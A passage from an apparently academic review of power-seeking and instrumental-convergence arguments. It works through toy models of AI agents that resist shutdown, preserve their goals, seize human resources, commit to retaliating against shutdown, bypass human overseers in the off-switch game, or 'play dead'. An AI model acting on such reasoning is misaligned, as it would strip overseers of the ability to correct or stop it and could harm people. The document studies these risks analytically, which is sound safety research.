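The bias towards having more choices later can be much larger. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day. The agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes of independent value, waiting on the first day is best for 90 percent of agents, just as staying on was for the robot with nine shades of paint.

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent makes a series of choices. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what its later self will choose and takes that as given. Gallow finds the bias in both kinds of agent, but denies that it favours survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but offers further choices if it lives. A random agent may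 well choose to play.

A simple version shows how strong this preference can be. Suppose one round kills the agent with probability 1/6, and an agent that survives can choose among nine outcomes. Death, the safe option and those nine outcomes all have independent values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The best of the nine has an average value of 0.9 and death has an average value of 0.5, so playing is better than the safe option for (1/6 × 0.5) + (5/6 × 0.9), or about 83 percent, of agents. This seems strange because we expect an agent to mind dying, but here death's value is drawn in the same way as any other outcome's. Gallow adds that other people force an agent to make decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer choices.

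In the discussion of Gallow's draft, a reader argued that most random agents would improve their technology and gather resources early, to have more control later. Gallow replied that more plans may begin this way, but those plans also leave more to chance, and it is hard to say which of these two biases is stronger. Gallow was confident only that a resolute agent is as likely to prefer one complete plan to another as the reverse. The reader answered that this implies little about first steps. Even if any plan that begins with improving technology had even odds against any plan that doesn't, nearly all agents' best plans could still begin with improving technology.

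The reader then proposed a setting without randomness, where improving technology doesn't increase the number of later actions. In a small version, an agent has 1,000 steps and must turn a dial up or down by 0.01 on each one. It can instead spend the first step fetching a better tool, after which each turn moves the dial by 0.1. The dial can finish up to 10 from its starting point without the tool and up to 99.9 with it. If the agent wants the dial to end as close as possible to a target, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 of the start, fetching the tool is best for about 90 percent of targets.

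However, if every sequence of turns had its own independent value, fetching the tool would be best for only a third of agents, because only a third of the possible sequences begin with it. The disagreement is therefore largely about goals. Technology is widely useful to agents that care about where the dial finishes, as long as many of their targets are out of reach without it. If all the targets were within 10 of the start, hardly any agent would fetch the tool. Gallow's model shows that a bias towards resources depends on goals having some structure, but it doesn't show that random agents lack such a bias in general.

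### Would an agent keep its goals?

Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will certainly choose *a*. Among random agents that care only about which of the two they get, half prefer *b* and keep their desires. The other half prefer *a* and are indifferent between keeping and changing their desires. If the indifferent agents choose at random, 75 percent of all agents keep their desires.

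An agent might also care whether its desires change. There are then three possible histories: it keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If the values of these histories are independent draws from one distribution, each history is equally likely to be the best, so two thirds of agents keep their desires. Gallow claims only that the share exceeds 50 percent in this decision, and expects something similar in many others but not in all. One exception is an agent that wants to press a certain button when pressing it will change that desire, because the best way to satisfy the desire is to press the button.

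In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler question whether rationality gives any such support to keeping one's goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Since instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for agents with almost any goal, it can appeal only to means-rationality. But they argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

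A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* restates the argument using an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. According to the argument, she is never irrational.

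The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses it. The paper calls this the "delay objection" and answers that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail. The critic responds that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, whether or not the agent still has that goal when she fails to achieve it.

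The critic seems right about the agents in Gallow's model, which rank whole histories by their present desires. If Marian is such an agent and most values histories with a blue wall, she presses the button. A different kind of agent would judge each future day by the goal it has that day. It would have no reason to press the button, and another participant in the discussion notes that it would want to give itself a very easy goal. But Southan says the argument doesn't assume agents of this kind.

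Southan claims only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. Keeping a goal can still be rational, because it usually makes success more likely. The argument also doesn't predict what any agent will do, since an agent might preserve its goals for other reasons, such as the way its developers built it. The objection therefore leaves Gallow's calculation intact, but the calculation applies only to agents that judge the future by their present desires.

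### How a cost offsets a tendency

Options usually have a price, and Tarsney leaves it to future work to calculate how often random agents would pay one. We can do this for a simple case. Suppose an agent can have a single outcome for nothing or pay a cost c to choose from nine others. The ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let x be the utility of the free outcome and m the utility of the best of the nine. The agent pays when

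m − c > x

For a given m, this happens with probability m − c, or never if m is less than c. All nine utilities are below m with probability m⁹, so m has probability density 9m⁸. The share of agents that pay is therefore

∫ (m − c) × 9m⁸ dm, from m = c to m = 1, which equals 0.9 − c + c¹⁰/10.

The last term is less than 0.0001 for costs up to 0.5, so we can ignore it there. Without a cost, 90 percent of agents choose the larger set. A cost of 0.3 reduces this to 60 percent. A cost of 0.4 reduces it to 50 percent, so knowing that one set has nine times as many outcomes no longer helps us predict the choice.

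If the larger set has k outcomes and choosing it lowers its utility by c, the share is k/(k + 1) − c + cᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1). This is never more than 1 − c, so a loss of 0.5 keeps the share from rising above half, however many outcomes the set has. Weaker tendencies are easier to offset. With two outcomes against one, a loss of about 0.17 makes the odds even. These are large losses, though, since an outcome's best and worst possible utilities differ by only 1.

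The case that Tarsney would most like to see calculated is one in which the agent has only a limited chance of gaining power and loses something if it fails. Suppose an attempt to reach the nine outcomes succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the agent gets the single outcome anyway, minus a penalty f. The attempt is worthwhile when

qm + (1 − q)(x − f) > x, which is true exactly when m − x > f(1 − q)/q.

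The risk therefore has the same effect as a certain cost of f(1 − q)/q. With a penalty of 0.3, the results are:

| Chance of success | Equivalent certain cost | Share of agents that try |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.03 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 60% |
| 43% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.90 | 3% |

If failure has no penalty, 90 percent of agents try however slim their chance of success, as in the earlier case of an agent that tries to stay on but may end up off anyway. Fewer agents try when the penalty is higher. A lower chance of success also reduces the number that try, but only if failure has a penalty.

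An agent could also intrinsically dislike seeking power, which would lower the value it places on doing so. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. Suppose half of agents have an aversion of 0.4 and half have an equally strong attraction. About 50 percent of the averse agents and nearly all of the attracted ones choose the nine outcomes. The overall share is about 75 percent, so the tendency is weaker than before but still clear.

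These calculations assume that every agent loses the same amount. In practice, a delay matters a great deal to an agent that must deliver milk quickly and hardly at all to one with no deadline. If a delay reduced the payoff by 0.4 for half of agents and by nothing for the other half, 70 percent would choose the larger set.

The effect of a utility penalty for choosing the larger set also depends on how each agent's utility is distributed across the outcomes. Suppose each agent gives one of the ten outcomes utility 1 and the rest 0. Nine out of ten such agents choose the larger set at any penalty below 1. Now suppose each agent wants only to avoid one outcome, and gives it utility 0 and the rest 1. Without a penalty, one in ten chooses the larger set to avoid the single outcome in the smaller set, and the rest are indifferent. If the indifferent agents choose at random, 55 percent of all agents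 choose the larger set. With a penalty of just 0.01, the indifferent agents all take the single outcome, and the share choosing the larger set falls to 10 percent.

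## What changes when other agents share the environment?

The calculations so far assume that one agent makes all the choices and that other people are part of an environment with fixed probabilities. Real people respond to what an agent does and may want the same resources. An agent can keep its own options open without taking options away from other people, so the argument for catastrophe needs a further step.

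Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems give no reason to expect an agent to be dangerous in the first place. At most they show that an agent would resist shutdown, which answers the objection that we could always switch a dangerous agent off. But an agent might protect itself to "benefit humanity, drink green tea, or save the whales". Thorstad calls the problem "premise shifting", because the theorems support a different premise from the one the argument requires.

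Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents gather resources at others' expense. They say there is no formal understanding yet of whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. In a project that Turner mentored, Stavrianos tried to formalise the intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources, because it wasn't clear how to state that intuition precisely.

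Thorstad allows that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. But to stay on, an agent only has to take away people's option to switch it off. It could do this by moving to a computer they don't control, or by becoming too useful to lose, and either would leave people most of their other options. How much more it would have to take away depends on how hard people try to regain the ability to switch it off. If they would use every means they have, an agent that cares enough about staying on has a reason to take those away too.

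### Resources at no net cost

An older model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), represents resources explicitly. It divides the universe into finitely many regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent takes one action in each region, and some actions are possible only if it sends particular resources there. Actions can also use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows the best strategy available.

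Suppose the agent doesn't care what state one of the regions ends up in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a *cheap lunch* if every step gives back all the resources the agent put in and at least one step gives back something extra. They prove three results:

- If a cheap lunch needs only resources that an optimal strategy isn't using in other regions, some optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
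- If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- Every optimal strategy still does so if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

The proofs are short. If a strategy extracts nothing from the region, adding the cheap lunch gives the agent resources it can use without losing anything elsewhere. The effect on the region itself either doesn't matter to the agent or matters less than the gain.

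The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that taking the resources causes no net loss of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter. It requires each step to return what went in, so building a solar panel would not qualify, because a half-built panel has returned no energy.

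Other features of the model also limit what the agent has to give up. Only the final state matters and the agent can take as many steps as it likes, so delay doesn't matter, although it did for the agent that had to fetch milk quickly. The agent can also act in every region at once, so acting in one region doesn't take attention away from the others unless the modeller counts attention as a resource.

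In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an action in one region can't change the state of another, and it can destroy only the resources the agent sent to that region. So people who live there can fight off the agent's machines, but they can't attack anything it keeps elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model handles other agents only if we assume that the agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions, whoever lives in the region.

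A "Bit Universe" illustrates the results. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It tries to maximize the number of 1s, giving some regions more weight than others.

Suppose people live in a region with the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 and want to keep that pattern. The only other region has four 0s, and the agent starts without energy. If it gives the people's region no weight, it burns all four of their bits and uses the energy to fill the other region with 1s. If it gives their region twice the weight of the other, it burns three bits in the other region, turns both of the people's 0s into 1s, and uses the last unit of energy on the other region's remaining bit. The people lose their pattern in both cases.

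Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weights, so they could easily give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region, which isn't obviously bad. In the example, this helps people who want more 1s but not people who want their pattern left alone. To help people whatever they want, the agent must also value the states they value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it probably won't, since human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies that this is a separate claim, which the theorems don't support. That seems right, because the theorems take the agent's utility function as given.

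The model is more useful against the argument that a powerful agent would leave us alone because resources are so plentiful in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent able to collect energy in the asteroid belt could also collect it on Earth, so anyone who claims it wouldn't bother has to show that Earth's resources are worth less than the resources needed to take them. They think this is implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. But that figure covers only what the agent would gain, and the resources it would need depend largely on what the people living on Earth would do.

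### When one agent's power reduces another's

People don't always have to compete for power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's.

Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. We can make this more exact by measuring an agent's power over an outcome as the highest probability with which it can guarantee that outcome, whatever the others do. For example, two friends are sharing a pizza and only one wants mushrooms. If that friend can guarantee mushrooms with probability p, the other can guarantee a pizza without them with probability at most 1 − p, so the more power one has, the less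 the other can have. This limit applies only to shared decisions, so friends who order separate pizzas can each have complete control over their own.

Another agent's options can help or harm us, depending on its goal. Suppose a person chooses one of two projects, and a machine that sees the choice then picks one of two ways to carry it out. The four possible results have independent values for the person, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the machine had only one way to carry out each project, the person would get the better of two results, worth 0.67 on average. With two ways, the average depends on the machine's goal, which we can assume the person takes into account:

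| The machine's goal | Average value for the person |
|---|---|
| The same as the person's | 0.80 |
| Unrelated to the person's | 0.62 |
| The opposite of the person's | 0.47 |

When the machine with the unrelated goal has an extra option, the person is slightly worse off because they can no longer determine the outcome alone. This is true even though the machine's goal doesn't involve obstructing anyone. The person therefore has a mild reason to want that machine to have fewer options, and a stronger reason to want the machine with the same goal to have more.

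In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo found a similar effect in simulations. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster. For each of many reward functions, the human agent first learned its best policy in a fixed environment. Harris and Suo then froze that policy and let the AI agent learn its best response. They measured each agent's POWER as the normalised average value it could expect from a state, given how both agents behaved. The two agents' rewards were statistically independent, so their goals were unrelated.

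The agents moved around a maze of 31 cells. Since each could be in any cell, there were 961 combinations of positions, and Harris and Suo calculated how the two agents' POWER was correlated across them. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. They then repeated the calculation with a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, so that each could block the other's way:

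| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although neither agent had a goal of helping or hindering the other. When short-sighted agents could pass through each other, the human agent had more POWER when the AI agent was in a corridor (0.680) than when the AI agent was at a junction (0.653) and had more places to go. The no-sharing rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because standing next to each other restricted both, so both benefited from keeping apart.

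For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was inside it and the AI agent was close enough to shut it in. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. This is the clearest case in the simulations of one agent gaining from controlling another.

How well these results apply to other settings depends on the agents' goals. The human agent's POWER depended on the AI agent's position even when the two could pass through each other, so rewards must have depended on both agents' positions. If each agent had cared only about its own position, neither would have affected the other until the no-sharing rule made blocking possible. The human agent also never adapted to the AI agent's arrival, and neither could trade, retaliate or make agreements. A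 negative correlation also doesn't measure the share of goals for which the AI agent would block the corridor. The simulations show that unrelated goals can produce a conflict over positions, but not that such goals usually lead one agent to disempower another.

### Retaliation, trade and law

Other agents can make power more expensive to take. Suppose trading with people is worth 6 to an agent, and seizing what they have is worth 10 if it works and −10 if it fails. If q is the chance of success, seizure is better than trade when

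10q − 10(1 − q) > 6, which is true exactly when q > 0.8.

If failure is worth −20 instead, the agent needs about an 87 percent chance of success for the gamble to be worth taking. If there is nobody to trade with and doing nothing is worth 0, the original gamble is worth taking at any chance of success above 50 percent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade, but only while trade brings in more than it could get by force or other means. This limits the argument, made by some writers, that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. The principle of comparative advantage doesn't change this conclusion. It implies that two parties can do better by trading than by not trading, even if one is better at producing everything, but it doesn't compare trade with taking the other party's land and energy, which some agents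 could do.

Trade protects people better when it continues. At γ = 0.9 per year, a trade worth 6 every year is worth 60 in total, compared with 10 for a single seizure. But if the agent could run the seized farms and factories by itself and get 10 from them every year, seizure would be worth 100. People are therefore safer if they keep producing something the agent can't produce without them.

Punishing failed attempts does little to deter an agent that almost never fails. When q is close to 1, seizure is worth about 10 no matter how severe the punishment for failure, so only retaliation after a *successful* seizure can make trade the better choice. In this example, that retaliation would have to destroy more than 4 of the 10 units gained.

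Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to a critic who compares AI systems to states, which often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. They argue that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power between the two sides, and that it isn't clear humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. They agree with the critic, however, that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy its rivals.

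Other AI systems might provide the opposition that people can't. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a simple model in which many superintelligent systems exist and some share human values. If they all bargain, the systems that share our values get resources roughly in proportion to their numbers, so humanity survives. The conclusion is weaker if the systems fight instead, if the hostile ones can easily destroy humanity, or if those that share our values are less capable than the rest.

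Legal penalties make seizure less attractive, and secure legal rights make it less necessary, because an agent that can keep what it has doesn't need to control everyone who might take it. Cappelen and colleagues describe the opposite situation, where people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. They expect that a desire for power or self-preservation would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. The calculation above gives the same result. If an agent expects −5 instead of 6 when it doesn't seize anything, it should gamble whenever its chance of success is above 25 percent, compared with 80 percent when it could trade.

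### Why fewer options can be better

Extra options don't harm a lone agent if it can ignore them without loss. They can do harm when other agents can see them and respond. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he claims that $16,000 is his limit. To make his claim credible, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

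At $17,000, the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet and has no better offer does best to accept $16,000, so the buyer gains from having made higher prices too expensive for himself.

This is consistent with Tarsney's result that an agent never prefers a set of lotteries to a larger set that includes it. Before the bet, the buyer could not get the house for $16,000, because the seller would have held out for more. The bet changes what the seller does, so it gives the buyer an outcome that his earlier option set lacked. To apply the result in a game, we have to compare what an agent can bring about after others respond, rather than count the actions open to it.

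An AI agent could benefit from a restriction in the same way. If people will run only systems they can switch off, an agent that disables its off switch loses the computers, money and trust that people would otherwise have given it. For many goals, it could do better by leaving the switch alone. People must be able to check the restriction, and the agent must be unable to undo it secretly, or people have no reason to respond differently.

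Commitments can also make conflict worse. Schelling's buyer gains at the seller's expense, and an agent could similarly bind itself to retaliate against anyone who tries to shut it down. If people believed the threat, they might leave the agent running. If they didn't know about it, or had made a similar commitment, both sides could end up worse off than if neither had committed itself.

### The off-switch game

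An agent can also benefit from leaving people in control because their judgement is useful to it. This is the main idea of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original off-switch game. As in Garber and colleagues' version, an assistant can act immediately, switch itself off or let a human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the assistant can't tell which. Its choices have these expected values:

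- Acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the action only when it is good.

Now suppose the human makes mistakes, and with probability e blocks a good action or allows a bad one. The value of deferring is then

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

With an error rate of 10 percent, deferring is still worth 4.6. Above e = 3/7, or about 43 percent, the assistant does better to switch itself off than to ask. It still has no reason to bypass the human, because acting immediately is worth −2 whatever the human's error rate.

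The assistant has reason to bypass the human only when it is more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting immediately is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the human's error rate. Deferring is therefore better only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. As an assistant gets better at predicting what the human wants, it will keep deferring only if the human's judgement also improves.

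All of this assumes that the assistant's goal is to give the human what the human wants, and that it is uncertain only about what that is. Suppose instead that the assistant gets 10 from acting, whatever happens to the human, and 0 from being off. Deferring to a human who never errs is then worth only 6, because the human blocks the action 40 percent of the time. This assistant bypasses the human at any error rate, and uncertainty about the human's payoff doesn't change its choice because its own payoff doesn't depend on the human's.

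Deferring can still be better for an assistant that doesn't care only about the human. Suppose it values the human's payoff fully but also gets a private benefit b whenever the action goes ahead. Acting is worth b − 2, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 6 + 0.6b, so deferring is better as long as b is less than 20. That limit equals the harm a bad action would do to the human. Below it, the assistant would rather have the human stop a bad action than collect the private benefit. If the human is wrong 10 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 15.7.

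## Do the results apply to a particular trained AI system?

In the off-switch game, the modeller chooses the assistant's goal, whereas a real AI system gets its goals, if it has any, from training. Thorstad argues that training doesn't draw values at random, so we can learn little about an agent from facts about most permutations of its values.

Thorstad's example uses the two-room environment. An agent values shutdown at 3, each spot in the left room at 2, each spot in the right room at 1, and everything else at 0. In the order ∅, start, L₀, L₁, L₂, R₀, R₁, R₂, its values are

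(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and R₂, we get (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and an agent with those values goes right. If we swap the values of shutdown and L₁ instead, the agent goes left. The eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. By direct count, 1,210 of them make one of the rooms better than shutdown for an agent that maximises average reward, 321 make shutdown better, and 149 produce a tie.

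None of this affects the original agent, which acts on its own values and not on permutations of them. The permutations might matter if slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of them, because then, if developers train many such agents, many will avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that we can't assess this claim in Turner and colleagues' model, which doesn't represent training, and that it is doubtful for agents that are good at learning values. He extends the example of the old lady by adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her. Eighteen of the 24 permutations of his values now favour a crime, but adding these options does little to raise the chance that he would have grown up wanting to commit one.

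We can calculate how strongly training would have to favour the right values. Suppose it makes each arrangement that favours shutdown w times as likely as each one that favours a room. Leaving out ties, the chance of getting an agent that shuts down is

321w / (321w + 1,210)

This chance is 21 percent if w is 1, 73 percent if w is 10 and 96 percent if w is 100. If the agent had a million times as many ways to stay on, w would have to be a million times larger to give the same chances. Thorstad's example suggests that this may not be hard. Someone who learns to care about other people doesn't have to learn separately to avoid each crime, so w can grow with the list of crimes, but only if training teaches general concerns that carry over to new cases. Tarsney also allows that AI agents may predictably have values that make them less inclined to seek power.

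### Retargetable training

Turner and Tadepalli bring training into the theory by replacing the optimal agent with any procedure that takes a parameter θ and produces a decision. The parameter can be an agent's utility function, or it can be the reward function that developers use in a training run. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure leads to an outcome in set A. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation φ reverses every preference for A:

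if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

Applying φ to different parameters gives different results, so for any θ, at least as many of its permutations favour B as favour A. This is the same argument as for the two rooms, but it doesn't require the agent to be optimal.

A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* if each θ has n such permutations and they meet two further conditions. The parameters they produce must belong to the set under consideration, and no two permutations may produce the same parameter, even from different starting points. Each parameter that favours A then has n partners that favour B, and it shares none of them with another parameter. Therefore, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

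Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has only three outcomes. The player can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 have six permutations:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
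| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's turns the first row into the second, and swapping it with the apple's turns the first row into the third. The same swaps turn the fourth row into the fifth and sixth. Each permutation that favours death therefore yields two that favour survival, so four of the six permutations favour survival and two favour death.

Procedures that don't maximise utility can be retargetable too. One example is a procedure that picks an outcome at random, which survives two times in three regardless of its parameter. Another is a simple learner that tries several actions, estimates their rewards and then repeats the best one. But a procedure that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its parameter never makes it do anything else.

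This addresses the objection that no real agent is optimal, but not Thorstad's objection, because the theorem still weights every permutation of θ equally.

### Better explorers

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and they argue for this using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the only reward is a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. DQN, an influential learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room. Changing the item rewards can't make its agents leave, so DQN is not retargetable away from that room.

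A better algorithm might explore three more rooms. An agent that stays in the first room can get a key, and one that leaves can get a sword. If the reward for the key is higher and the agent stays, swapping the two rewards makes it leave, so this algorithm is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also allow the agent to finish with both items. An agent that finds the best result then leaves whenever both rewards are positive, even without the swap. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much more effectively, to be even more retargetable.

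They apply the same reasoning to the real world. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 failed to resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complex behaviour, not because they lacked a reason to. A method that can train agents for many difficult tasks can also train them for tasks that require power.

However, a better learner also follows a safe reward function more reliably. Turner and Tadepalli note that if the only reward is for staying at the starting point, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. Because a more capable agent's behaviour depends more closely on its training reward, greater ability makes careless rewards more dangerous and careful ones more effective. We therefore still need to know which rewards developers will choose.

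Turner and Tadepalli list three situations in which their results don't apply or aren't a cause for concern:

- The AI is aligned with human interests. For example, we may want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation.
- Its decision-making isn't retargetable.
- Its decision-making is retargetable only over actions, and not over final outcomes. This seems less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

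The paper's argument also depends on a link between the reward function and the trained agent's goals. The paper speculates that different reward functions would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar reply more directly to Thorstad's objection. They accept that training shapes an agent's goal and count only the goals in what they call the *training-compatible goal set*. This set contains every reward function under which the trained agent took the best available action in every state it visited during training.

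For example, in the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit this training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar argue that training does not determine the rewards of unvisited states, so permuting those rewards gives a goal that still fits the training. They therefore swap the rewards of shutdown and a recurrent state, and conclude that when n recurrent states qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. As γ approaches 1, every reachable recurrent state eventually qualifies.

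The first step of this argument also requires that the agent could not have reached those unvisited states during training, a condition Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose the agent could have opened a door during training but always walked past it. If we now give the room behind the door a very high reward, walking past was a mistake, so the new reward function no longer fits the agent's behaviour. The argument works if the new situation was out of reach until developers put the agent there.

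Krakovna and Kramar list several other assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal compatible with its training must be equally likely. There must be finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, and a high enough γ. The new situation must also be so different that the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

The definition of the new situation also requires that the agent hasn't visited the shutdown state in training. If developers often shut the agent down during training, and shutdown in the new situation leads to the same state, that state's reward can no longer be swapped freely. A modeller could instead treat shutdown in a new building as a new state, so the prediction again depends on how we describe outcomes.

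The assumption that compatible goals are equally likely is the hardest to accept. In CoinRun, both goals depend on features (coins and the ends of levels) that the agent can also find in new levels, so neither goal gives each new state an arbitrary value. If an agent has learned to value a feature, its training already determines much of what it will value in a new environment.

Training can make shutdown more or less attractive to an agent. An agent that wants coins has reason to stay on while it can still reach more coins, but one that has learned to do what its operators ask has reason to accept shutdown when they ask. Suppose three recurrent states qualify and exactly three compatible goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown. If all these goals are equally likely, 75 percent of trained agents avoid shutdown. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown ten times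 as likely as each of the others, only about 23 percent do.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is useful when we know almost nothing about how an agent will generalize from its training to a new situation. It narrows Thorstad's objection to a disagreement about how training determines the value an agent assigns to things it has never encountered.

### Small changes after training

Deployment is often much closer to training than this. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown as a set of "safe" states the agent can't leave.

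Gunter and colleagues' first result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy whose value is within ε of the best shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a similar enough environment, every policy whose value is within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, as long as it doesn't "play dead". They measure similarity with a *bisimulation metric*, which compares states by their rewards and by where actions lead from them.

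An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but can be left. For example, suppose the new environment has a standby mode that gives the same reward as shutdown, but the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of waking up at each step. Standby and shutdown are almost identical under the metric, but an agent that always chooses standby never shuts down permanently. In such cases, an arbitrarily small change in the environment can make a safe agent unsafe.

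Their second result doesn't require a reward function, so it can apply to a language model. The state is the model's input, represented by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The actions are the words or parts of words the model can produce, and the policy is the model. If small changes to the embedding have only a limited effect on the model's output, the probability of shutdown can fall only at a limited rate as the inputs move away from those in testing.

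These results don't contradict Krakovna and Kramar's, which assume a drastic change of situation. They help developers who can keep deployment close to testing and already have an agent that accepts shutdown. Knowing the training reward isn't enough to apply the first result, because the agent may have learned a different goal. The definition of safety is also fairly weak. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, and still count as safe if it shut down later.

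They also describe an earlier design that shows why Krakovna and Kramar rule out negative rewards. If every reward is negative except for a reward of 0 at shutdown, an optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can. Such an agent is fairly safe but does no useful work.

### The goal of a language model

Turner has since criticized the original theorems' focus on optimal policies. Another researcher had told him in an online discussion that thinking about such policies at all was misguided, because the best policy in anything like the real world would need infinite computation. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that not listening had been "a serious error and made my work way less impactful".

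The training reward is not necessarily the agent's goal, so we also have to decide what counts as a language model's goal before we can apply a theorem about goals to it.

One candidate is the user's instruction. If we replace "cherry" with "apple" in a request, a model that follows instructions will usually aim for a different fruit, so it is retargetable through its text input. If we picked requests at random from a long list of outcomes, most would probably require the model to keep running for a while. But an instruction mentions one or two outcomes rather than giving every outcome a value, so the model has to work out the rest.

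Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. The instruction hadn't mentioned harm, so the model must have supplied that consideration itself. Thorstad concludes that a badly worded goal is less dangerous for a model that understands morality than for a system that takes its goal literally.

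The test is good evidence that GPT-4o could identify what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do as an agent, because a model whose only goal was approval would give the same answer as one whose goal was people's wellbeing.

### Models that follow the grader

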